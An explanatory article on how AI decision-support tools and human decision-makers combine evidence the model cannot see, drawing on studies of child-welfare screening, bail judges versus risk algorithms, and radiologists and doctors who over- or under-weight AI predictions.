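# How AI advisors should reason about evidence only the human decision-maker can observe

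## What changes when the person being advised can see something the advisor cannot?

AI decision support is software (the advisor) that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person (the decision-maker), who then makes the decision. Judges consult it when deciding whom to release before trial, doctors get alerts from it about patients who may deteriorate, and managers use it to screen job applicants. The advisor works from a record of the case, while the decision-maker can usually observe the case directly, or at least knows a good deal more about it than the record contains.

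When someone reports a child to the child protection hotline in one large Colorado county, a team of about five social workers decides, typically the next weekday morning, whether to send an investigator. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool that gives the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score represents the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years: under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The designers fitted the tool to roughly 500,000 past referrals, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with the agency. The tool does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers where it runs. But the team has heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looks up the score.

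A child with no history at the agency can get a low score even after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A child from a family with a long history there will probably get a high score even if the new allegation describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The workers trained on examples of both kinds before the trial. They are right to go against the score in either case, and better statistics on the same inputs would not have helped.

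### The setup

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give a compact notation for this situation. X is the recorded inputs, everything about the case that the advisor has. U is the unrecorded evidence, the facts that the decision-maker can observe and the advisor cannot. From X alone the advisor produces a recommendation R, which can be "act", "don't act" or no recommendation at all. The decision-maker takes R and U, plus however much of X she happens to know, and makes a decision D. An outcome Y follows, which depends on the decision and on the facts of the case, U included. (In Colorado the workers knew most of X too, since they could look up nearly every item behind the score by hand.)

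Suppose for now that everyone agrees on what a good outcome is. Let τ(x, u) be the expected gain from acting, rather than not acting, in a case with record x and unrecorded facts u. Someone who knew both x and u would act whenever τ(x, u) is at least zero. A system deciding alone sees only x, so it does best by acting whenever the *average* of τ(x, u) over all cases with record x is at least zero. The two rules differ where u changes the sign of the gain, and in those cases an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, is worth having.

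Sometimes U can be recorded but hasn't been yet, as with a paper file that nobody has scanned. But in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) doubt that the gap between what the human and the machine can observe will ever close in social settings, where researchers have long accepted that they cannot collect every relevant variable. They also prove that this gap makes it harder to learn how to advise. In their model, the machine has N possible rules for turning its inputs into advice and must learn from the results which is best. If the human and machine share all their information and each has access to the other's rules, the reward lost while learning grows with the square root of the logarithm of N. Private information alone can raise this to the square root of N itself, which amounts to trying the rules one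 by one. This is a worst case, and they give conditions under which learning is much faster.

### Broken legs

The standard example of unrecorded evidence comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation for predicting who will go to the cinema. In Grove and Meehl's 1996 retelling, the equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of seeing a film on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor fractured a femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with 84%. The injury is so rare that no one thought to include it in the equation, yet it settles the matter. Each such fact may occur in very few cases, but there are many different ones, and together they may cover a sizeable share of the people whom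 the equation gets wrong.

Meehl used the example largely as a warning. Anyone can check a hip cast, and everybody knows that it keeps people at home, but a parole board member who feels that a prisoner has changed can't be sure that this is true or that it affects the risk of reoffending. Grove and Meehl add that if a clinician and a formula agree on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, they do equally well on those 80, so the clinician would beat the formula overall if she were right in most of the other 20. Clinicians mostly do not beat the formula, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians who think they have spotted a broken leg tend to be wrong. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions in which mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 46% and clinicians in fewer than 6%.

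I̶t̶ is a good argument, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises.

Clinicians' disagreements with a formula include cases where they weighed the same facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that these errors could outweigh a smaller set of real broken-leg cases, where the clinician knows a relevant fact that the formula lacks and is usually right, and that talking clinicians out of every override might then make matters worse. They knew of no study that had tested this. Meehl's comparison also gives the clinician and the formula the same data, as Recht stresses, so the clinician's loss is weak evidence of what a clinician could do with a fact that the formula never had.

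Grove and Meehl provisionally advised overriding the statistical prediction only occasionally, for clear-cut reasons and with a high threshold. Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", in the sense that we can test people who say "this one is different" by counting how often they turn out to be right.

### What else an override can mean

A decision-maker may depart from the advice without having seen anything the advisor cannot. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes differences in the information people and models have from differences in their goals and in how they process information.

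When a decision-maker departs from a model's prediction, it is easy to mistake a difference in goals for evidence the model lacks. A banker may lend to a doubtful applicant to keep a client, and would do so even if the credit model had every fact. The Colorado score predicts removal to foster care, while Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers also considered whether a visit would help the child. In the sexual abuse example, the allegation is unrecorded evidence, but the legal duty to investigate is a constraint that a removal forecast leaves out, whatever its inputs.

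If a radiologist reads a scan better than a model does, a better model might match the radiologist's skill, because everything it needs is in the recorded data, X. It can't do the same when the radiologist is relying on unrecorded evidence, U. Some overrides are just noise, where the same person decides the same facts differently on different days. The decision-maker should follow the advice more often if noise explains the overrides, but doing so throws information away if U explains them.

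### Right on average, wrong at the bedside

A rule that uses only X has to give the same forecast for every case with the same record. Recht works out which forecast p is best when the penalty is the squared distance between p and what happens (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if not). If the outcome occurs in a share q of those cases, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q. So the best forecast is the outcome rate among cases with that record.

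Forecasts of this kind are calibrated, meaning that among cases given a probability of p, the outcome occurs in a share p. A calibrated score is an average over all the cases with that score, though *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that it is commonly mistaken for the true probability for each case. A model can even ignore part of its input and remain calibrated, as *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out. The accuracy lost by grouping unlike cases together is called grouping loss, and calibration checks do not detect it.

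Suppose an advisor puts a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating at 30%, and 300 of every 1,000 patients with the same record do deteriorate. The doctor at the bedside notices a sign that is not in the record. The sign is six times as common in patients who go on to deteriorate as in those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 6. A 30% risk is equivalent to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 6 gives 2.57, which is equivalent to a probability of 72%.

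That calculation assumes that the ratio is still 6 among patients *with this record*, which may not be true. If the sign is that the patient looks breathless, and the chart already has a low oxygen reading, many patients with that chart will look breathless whether or not they deteriorate. If the ratio falls to 2, the odds become 0.86 and the risk 46%. The counts below assume that the sign appears in 60% of the patients who deteriorate, and in either 10% (a ratio of 6) or 30% (a ratio of 2) of the rest.

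| Likelihood ratio, given the record | Deteriorate, sign present | Deteriorate, sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 180 of 250 (72%) | 120 of 750 (16%) |
| 2 | 180 of 390 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |

The average risk is 30% in both rows, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated in both. But 30% is not the best estimate in either row for any patient the doctor has looked at. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 50%, the sign should change the decision in the first row but not in the second.

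A doctor who multiplies by 6 when the correct factor is 2 has counted the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect, which means that people treat the advice and their own observations as independent when both rest partly on the same facts. To avoid it, the doctor has to know what went into the advice, and people often don't know. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports that child-abuse call screeners in earlier interview studies were unsure what information their model had.

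When the two sources are independent, each can make the other more valuable. For example, suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and there are two independent findings, one in the record and one at the bedside, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. Either finding alone raises the probability of disease to 17%, but together they raise it to 80%, which may be enough to treat.

The 30% was correct for the group it describes. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. The estimate starts at the rate for white men of 75, rises with a damaged heart valve, falls with a daily five-mile walk and rises again with an enlarged ventricle. Each figure is a correct frequency for the people it covers. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), likewise ties a forecast's validity to the information the forecaster takes into account. The doctor's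 only advantage is that she can put the patient in a narrower group than the advisor can. She may not know the outcome rate in that group, so Meehl would have asked for her track record.

### Gaps in the past data

Unrecorded evidence also affects what an advisor can learn. Past decisions often determine which outcomes people can observe, a problem known as selective labels. An agency learns what an investigation would have found only if a worker chose to investigate, and the Colorado county investigated about 30% of reports. Holstein and colleagues note that the usual statistical corrections assume the workers making these choices had no information that the model lacks.

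A related problem in comparing decisions is unobserved confounding, where an unrecorded factor U influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, if doctors treat the patients who look worst, and the record doesn't include how patients look, treated patients may do worse than untreated patients with identical records, so a helpful treatment can appear harmful.

We leave a person in charge in the hope of complementarity, where the human and the advisor together do better than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define this as the team having a lower loss than either the human or the advisor alone. They point out that this can be checked only once the outcomes are known, and that a poor doctor and a poor model can meet the condition by doing slightly better together than either does alone.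 The condition doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe the doctor or the model about the next patient.

### What the advisor can do

For the patient at 30%, with treatment worthwhile above 50%, the advisor has five options. It can recommend against treatment without qualification. It can recommend against treatment unless the patient looks worse than the doctor would expect from these chart readings, which points her towards the ratio of 2 rather than the ratio of 6. It can ask whether the sign is present and then recalculate. It can defer, under a rule that leaves cases of this type to the doctor. Or it can say nothing, in which case the doctor does whatever she would have done without it. Unless it asks, the advisor has to choose among these options from X alone. Asking can move part of U into X, but it takes the doctor's time and requires the advisor to trust her answer.

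## Do judges decide better because of what they see in court?

A bail judge decides, usually within two days of an arrest, whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction, and the judge has far more information than a risk model does. Even so, judges don't seem to predict very well. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes judges in Essex County, New Jersey, who in 1977–78 wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between those predictions and the defendants' records 20 years later was only about 0.2. That alone doesn't show whether seeing the defendant improves a judge's predictions, because a model with fewer facts might have done even worse.

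### Using the lenient judges' cases

Selective labels make it hard to compare a judge with a model that would release some of the people she jailed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around this by using differences in leniency between judges in New York City. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

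The comparison starts with everyone the lenient judges released. The model selects the riskiest of them to jail, one after another, until the share in jail matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compare the crime rate among those still free with the rate among the people the stricter judge released. Both rates come from people who were actually released, so the researchers never need the outcome of someone who stayed in jail.

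In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may put more weight on violence or racial disparities than a model of overall crime does, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked those outcomes too. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

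### A model of the judge against the judge

That comparison was between the model and judges who decided without it. A second comparison in the same paper bears more directly on unrecorded evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded inputs, then tested a rule that jails the people this "predicted judge" was most likely to jail. The model had no data on who went on to offend and no facts from outside the record, yet the rule did better than the real judges.

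A model of a judge's decisions keeps only the part that the record explains. It averages out other influences on the judge, such as the defendant's manner, a worried relative in the public seats or a bad night's sleep. If those influences had been useful on the whole, removing them would have made the decisions worse.

Suppose a court sees 100 defendants with a light record, of whom 10 would offend if released, and 100 with a heavy record, of whom 30 would. Every judge jails 10 from the light group and 40 from the heavy group. A model of these choices ranks everyone with a heavy record as more likely to go to jail, so if the court used that ranking to jail 50 people, all 50 would come from the heavy group.

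| Who decides | Offenders among the 150 released | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted judge | 25 | 16.7% |
| Judge who picks at random within each group | 27 | 18.0% |
| Perceptive judge (half of those she jails would have offended) | 15 | 10.0% |

The predicted judge does better than the erratic judge and much worse than the perceptive one, although the two real judges jail the same number of people from each group. A court with nine erratic judges and one perceptive judge averages 17.2%, so the predicted judge still does better than the court's average.

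The New York result is an average of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges' inconsistency did more harm than their private information did good. The inconsistency might come from a judge's mood, or from giving too much weight to something conspicuous about the case, such as the defendant's appearance, and there is evidence for both. Louisiana judges hand down sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses a game it was expected to win, according to research that Ludwig and Mullainathan review. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) also found that an algorithm given only a mug shot can account for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing decisions. Judges see a defendant's face, which a criminal record omits, but it may have very little to do with who comes back to court.

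But none of this shows that every judge lacks useful evidence. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that pooling judges means assuming they all have the same preferences and private information. Finding a perceptive judge requires looking at judges separately.

### Judges who can override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for judges who had an algorithm's advice. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past arrests and convictions, and pending charges. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest before the case ends. It recommends detaining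 defendants with the top score for a new arrest, who made up about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else.

Judges could override for any reason. They did so in 12% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. The advice still had some pull, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. (A recommendation may also give a judge cover: Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that lenient ones raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.)

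An override may only mean that the judge is more lenient than the people who set the cutoff. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm *at her own release rate*. If she releases 80% of defendants, her rival is a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure is

Δ = (misconduct rate among those she released) − (misconduct rate among those the rule would have released),

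where misconduct means missing court or a new arrest. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, and merely moves the cutoff, gets a Δ of zero. A judge with useful extra evidence should get a negative one.

The second term includes people whom judges detained, so it has to be estimated. Among people below a given score, the method plots the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. It then extends the trend line to the point where a judge would release everybody. The misconduct rate there is the estimate for the whole group, and repeating this at different scores gives the algorithm's results at each release rate.

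On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants.

The lottery result follows from comparing two misconduct rates. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. Had they released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants must have been safer than the released ones, with a misconduct rate of about 9% if released. That 9% is rough, because dividing the one-point standard error on the 14.7% by the 17% of defendants who were jailed gives a standard error of about six points. The conclusion that most of these judges did worse than the score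 is much safer than the conclusion that most did worse than chance.

The estimate that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm is also uncertain. The standard error on the share who did worse is 6 points, so the share who did better is less than two standard errors from zero. Against a more sophisticated model using the same inputs, the share who did better fell to about 5%.

### Could the comparison be unfair to the judges?

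Judges may pursue aims that the algorithm leaves out, although the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still care more about a violent crime than a missed hearing, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and arrests for violence, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also favour some defendants for reasons the law forbids, but at least 74% of judges still did worse within every group defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

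Rearrest is a weak point of nearly all this research because it depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. A judge may correctly see that a young man is harmless and release him, but the decision will count as a mistake if he is rearrested because officers patrol his street heavily. The algorithm would count as correct for predicting the rearrest, even though it had predicted the effect of policing. This is a reason to give more weight to the result for missed hearings, which depends much less on policing and is in the same direction.

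The result depends almost entirely on the extrapolated lines. If the authors had ignored the random assignment of judges and assumed either the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But the lines don't have to extend far, because at the lower scores there is usually at least one judge who releases everybody. When the authors extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

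In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues develop a method for a randomised trial, which they used to study a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomly selects the cases in which the judge receives the score, and the score can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants in each arm, judges with the score release 720 people who then behave well, and judges without it release 700. Because of the randomisation, both arms contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. We can therefore infer that judges with the score jailed about 20 fewer such people, without knowing which defendants those were.

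This shows whether a score improves judges' decisions. It is harder to tell whether judges decide better than the score would alone, because the score may favour release in cases where judges in both arms chose jail, and no one sees what would have happened had those defendants been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore derive only a range for that comparison.

They also describe the evidence on giving judges scores as inconsistent. Two before-and-after studies of reforms that included the score found more releases without bail and no change in misconduct. A third found less misconduct, and a fourth found that more defendants eventually missed court. In an earlier randomised trial, a simple risk tool combined with phone reminders raised the share of defendants released on their own promise to return from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed hearings, though the reminders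 may account for much of this result.

### What the better judges had to go on

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city hardly saw the defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The defendant then appeared by video link from the jail, the hearing usually took less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Most of the information judges had beyond the algorithm's inputs came from the same report: a description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and a pretrial officer's notes, for example that the defendant was a threat to a victim. The study is therefore good evidence about how judges use extra facts, but it tells us little about what they can learn from a defendant's face or voice.

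It also means that the court could give the algorithm some of this material, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

To see what distinguishes the better judges, the researchers divide the judges into two groups. Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the top 10%, so the researchers call a judge low-skill if she has at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. This definition of high-skill is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse than the algorithm.

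They then use the predicted judge again, this time with a separate model for each group. The two models produce almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's, so the groups must use the recorded inputs in much the same way. The groups also override about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. But the high-skill judges have lower misconduct rates than the model of their own decisions, while the low-skill judges have higher rates than theirs. The average across judges in New York would have hidden this difference.

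The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The authors also coded facts from the reports that the algorithm doesn't use, but adding them to the models explained little. Even with these facts included, predictable habits account for about 1.0 of the low-skill group's 3.5 points and almost none of the high-skill group's advantage. The better judges may have been reading details or combinations of facts that nobody coded. But this is inferred from the unexplained differences, which also include luck, especially because the authors used the same outcomes to form the groups.

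Luck can't fully explain the differences between judges, because they persist over time. When each judge's cases were split into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose predicted Δ from the first half was one point higher had a Δ about 0.69 points higher in the second. This doesn't prove that the best judges would beat the algorithm again.

The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the others to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, which predict misconduct poorly, according to the paper. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which do predict it. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable change among high-skill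 judges. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants. All of these judges had private information in the technical sense, but for many of them that information was an upsetting case from earlier in the week.

A survey asked 28 of the judges which facts they use. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to say they give substantial weight to things like mental health, drug use and money, and 19 points less likely to say this about demographic facts, chiefly race. The survey is small and asked about setting cash bail, and people aren't always right about their own reasons. But the answers fit the court records. In similar cases, high-skill judges ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often than low-skill judges, and supervision 13 points more often. Low-skill judges relied more on cash bail.

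Those conditions also suggest another explanation. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a low misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. She would still be using what she knows about the defendant, but to choose a remedy, which can't be done with a score for release or detention.

A court that wanted to let only its better judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them in advance. Years of experience, political affiliation, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

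### Mistakes that no hidden fact can excuse

A judge can always answer a statistician by saying that she saw something. Rambachan asks when that answer can't be true, whatever she saw.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants with record A, and 40% of them fail to appear. She also detains some defendants with record B, and on the worst assumption consistent with the data, 30% of them would have failed to appear if released. We can estimate that limit because cases are assigned randomly, and other judges release some of the people she would detain. She could have had fewer missed hearings with the same number of people in jail by detaining some of the first group and releasing as many of the second. If her private evidence had been informative and she had used it properly, she would have kept the worst risks out of the group she released.

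The test depends on an assumption about her aims. If she dislikes jailing people with record A, for instance because many are parents of small children, the pattern may be deliberate. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic may affect what a judge wants, no pattern of decisions can reveal a prediction mistake. So the test compares people who are alike in the characteristics that might affect her preferences, such as race, and assumes that the other characteristics matter to her only as signs of risk.

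In New York City between 2008 and 2013, at least 20% of judges failed the test. Their mistakes were concentrated at the extremes, where they responded too little to the difference between people with clearly safe records and people with clearly risky ones. Passing the test doesn't mean that a judge knows something useful, because a judge who jailed people by coin toss within each type of record might well pass.

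Rambachan then estimates what would happen if an algorithm took over from the judges who failed. He defines social welfare as a weighted average of missed hearings and detentions, and calculates its worst-case value because nobody knows how detained people would have behaved. Automating only the extreme cases never lowered welfare compared with the judges' own decisions, and raised it by up to 20%. Automating every case raised welfare at some weights and lowered it by up to 25% at others.

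That loss may reflect the value of what judges see in the middling cases. But a worst-case calculation also penalises an algorithm for releasing anyone whose behaviour is unknown, even if the judge who jailed that person was guessing. Separating knowledge from guesswork requires comparing people with matching records whom the same judge treated differently.

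## Do clinicians decide better because of what they see in the patient?

Researchers can give some doctors a fact about a patient and withhold it from others, but a court can't do the same with judges and facts about a defendant. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. All of them saw the image and, depending on a random draw, also saw an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

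The history contained the treating doctor's notes on why she had ordered the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can help clarify an ambiguous image. For example, an opaque patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but blood and cancer become more plausible if the patient has no persistent cough.

The AI model worked from the image alone, so the history counts as unrecorded evidence here. But the whole history was in writing, and nobody in the experiment examined a patient. The model lacked the history mainly because privacy rules require people to review such text by hand before researchers can use it. A hospital could give much of it to a newer model. The experiment therefore measures the value of facts the advisor lacks, which differs slightly from the value of seeing the patient.

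### History helped a little, predictions didn't

The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible condition, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. The two broad findings in the main analysis are airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Most radiologists read 60 patients, 15 with each combination of information. A smaller group read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. This let the researchers compare one radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

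In the answer key, a condition is present if five chest specialists at another hospital gave it an average probability above 50%. A radiologist's error is the distance between her probability and the key, so an answer of 30% has an error of 0.3 if the condition is absent and 0.7 if it is present.

With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' average error was 0.226. Seeing the patient's history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists did pay attention to the predictions, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. Judged by this answer key, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

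The radiologists moved their judgments towards those of the AI, a better forecaster, but their accuracy did not improve on average because the benefits and harms cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure without them. They did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent.

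This way of scoring errors, by plain distance, could make advice look harmful when it rightly made radiologists less certain. A radiologist who thinks a condition is 30% likely has an expected error of 0.42 after answering 30%, but only 0.30 after answering 0%. Under the squared penalty described earlier, the best answer would be 30%. The yes-or-no decisions about treatment and follow-up don't have this scoring problem, but they also got worse when the AI was uncertain.

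### An answer key made of opinions

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mostly for patients they already suspect have the condition. Agreement with five specialists is a sensible substitute, but some results depend on it more than others. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other answer keys, including some based on the average answers of the other radiologists in the experiment. Negative numbers in the table mean smaller errors, and the standard errors are all about 0.004.

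| Answer key | Effect of history | Effect of AI predictions | Radiologists less accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists (main result) | −0.009 | +0.003 | 78% |
| Five specialists, clear-cut cases only | −0.004 | +0.007 | 61% |
| Other participants, with history | −0.014 | +0.008 | 43% |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | +0.019 | 48% |

The AI's predictions don't help on average under any of these keys. The benefit of the history is less certain. The specialists had read the history too, so a radiologist who also read it might agree with them more often even if it led them all to the wrong diagnosis. The benefit disappeared when the key came from people who had seen only the X-ray, though a diagnosis that needed the history can't get credit under such a key. The benefit also shrank to 0.002 when the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities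 for over- or underconfidence. The researchers consider their results robust, which seems right for the AI's predictions, but the history result is only modest evidence that the extra facts helped.

There is other evidence that the radiologists had information the AI's probabilities didn't capture. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, the radiologists gave higher probabilities when the condition was present. The researchers also calculated how well the AI's and radiologists' probabilities could perform if combined properly. On a standard measure of ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the combination 0.88.

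### Why good advice did harm

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers fitted an equation to their probabilities with and without the AI:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds before advice).

Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that holds *given what she already knows*. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction much too little weight compared with their own view. They also showed correlation neglect, since the equation fitted far better on the assumption that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

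Giving advice too little weight wastes it but does no damage. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30% and the correct calculation would take her to 60%. If she underweights the advice she may stop at 40%. That may or may not be enough to change her decision, but any change will be one that the correct calculation would also have made. (The proof assumes that d is exactly 1. Too much weight on the AI *can* do damage, but that wasn't the typical error here.)

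Correlation neglect is more dangerous. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, and the radiologist and the AI both estimate a 30% chance of disease from the same faint shadow. If the AI detected nothing that she missed, her estimate should stay at 30%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise her own, because 30% is twice the usual rate and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Her estimate would rise to 51% if she gave the AI full weight, and to 35% even at the estimated weight of 0.26.

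The median radiologist's choices implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above 33%. She would have been right to do nothing, but the AI's agreement led her to order a follow-up.

Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives 45% to X-rays that she puts at 30%, an AI answer of 30% should reassure her, but she still treats it as a warning. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a calculation that ignores this overlap would compare with the correct one.

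| Calculation that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Effect of AI predictions on error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than it should go | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these effects add up to about +0.002, which is why the average looked like nothing at all.

### The AI or the radiologist, but seldom both

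If people can't combine the advice with their own evidence, a hospital may do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to use the AI's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at about $10 and varied the cost of missing a condition.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist using it. Radiologists generally did better without the AI when it was uncertain, so there were few cases where the two were best working together. The AI's predictions also made radiologists about 4% slower.

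For airspace opacity, the AI would read almost every case if a missed case cost less than $100. If a missed case cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the AI would still handle the cases where their evidence couldn't change the decision, but they would see its prediction in the rest.

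These results are calculated from the experiment, and the study did not test this arrangement in a hospital. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently. The AI is also old (its developers published it in 2019), and a better one would probably be uncertain less often, which would leave fewer X-rays for radiologists to read alone. The paper leaves open whether its conclusion extends to generative AI, which can explain itself and answer questions.

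### Double counting with a warning on the screen

The radiologists had to guess how much their reading overlapped with the AI's. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) removed most of that guesswork in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish general practitioners written descriptions of patients who might have a bacterial urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, then estimated it again after seeing a test result.

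In one part of the experiment, doctors saw both a urine dipstick result and the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool, and the two always agreed. Some doctors learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and a reminder appeared with every case. The others learned that it hadn't. The first group should have changed their estimates less than the second, by about 7 percentage points on average. The two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 3 points.

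Doctors also prescribed antibiotics nearly twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick result with a positive prediction as when they saw the prediction alone, even though the prediction already included that result. This comparison covers only patients with weak symptoms, to whom the doctors rarely gave antibiotics at first.

An earlier part of the experiment tested how much weight the doctors gave the AI. Half saw a dipstick result and half saw an AI prediction. Both were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of healthy patients. The doctors who saw the AI prediction changed their estimates 41% less. About a third of them more or less ignored it, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick result.

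The doctors also gave too little weight to the AI's negative results. With this accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, so a negative result is more informative. The doctors correctly accounted for this with the dipstick, which medical school had taught them to use for ruling out infections. With the AI, they adjusted their beliefs by about the same amount after either result. A doctor who starts at a 50% chance of infection should go down to 25% after a negative AI result, but the estimates imply that the average doctor went down only to about 35%. Doctors were also 15 points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

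The patients were imaginary, and the doctors had never used the tool. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from radiology that doctors reject AI advice less often as they get feedback over time, though they still reject some of it. The experiment can't show whether the double counting would also fade.

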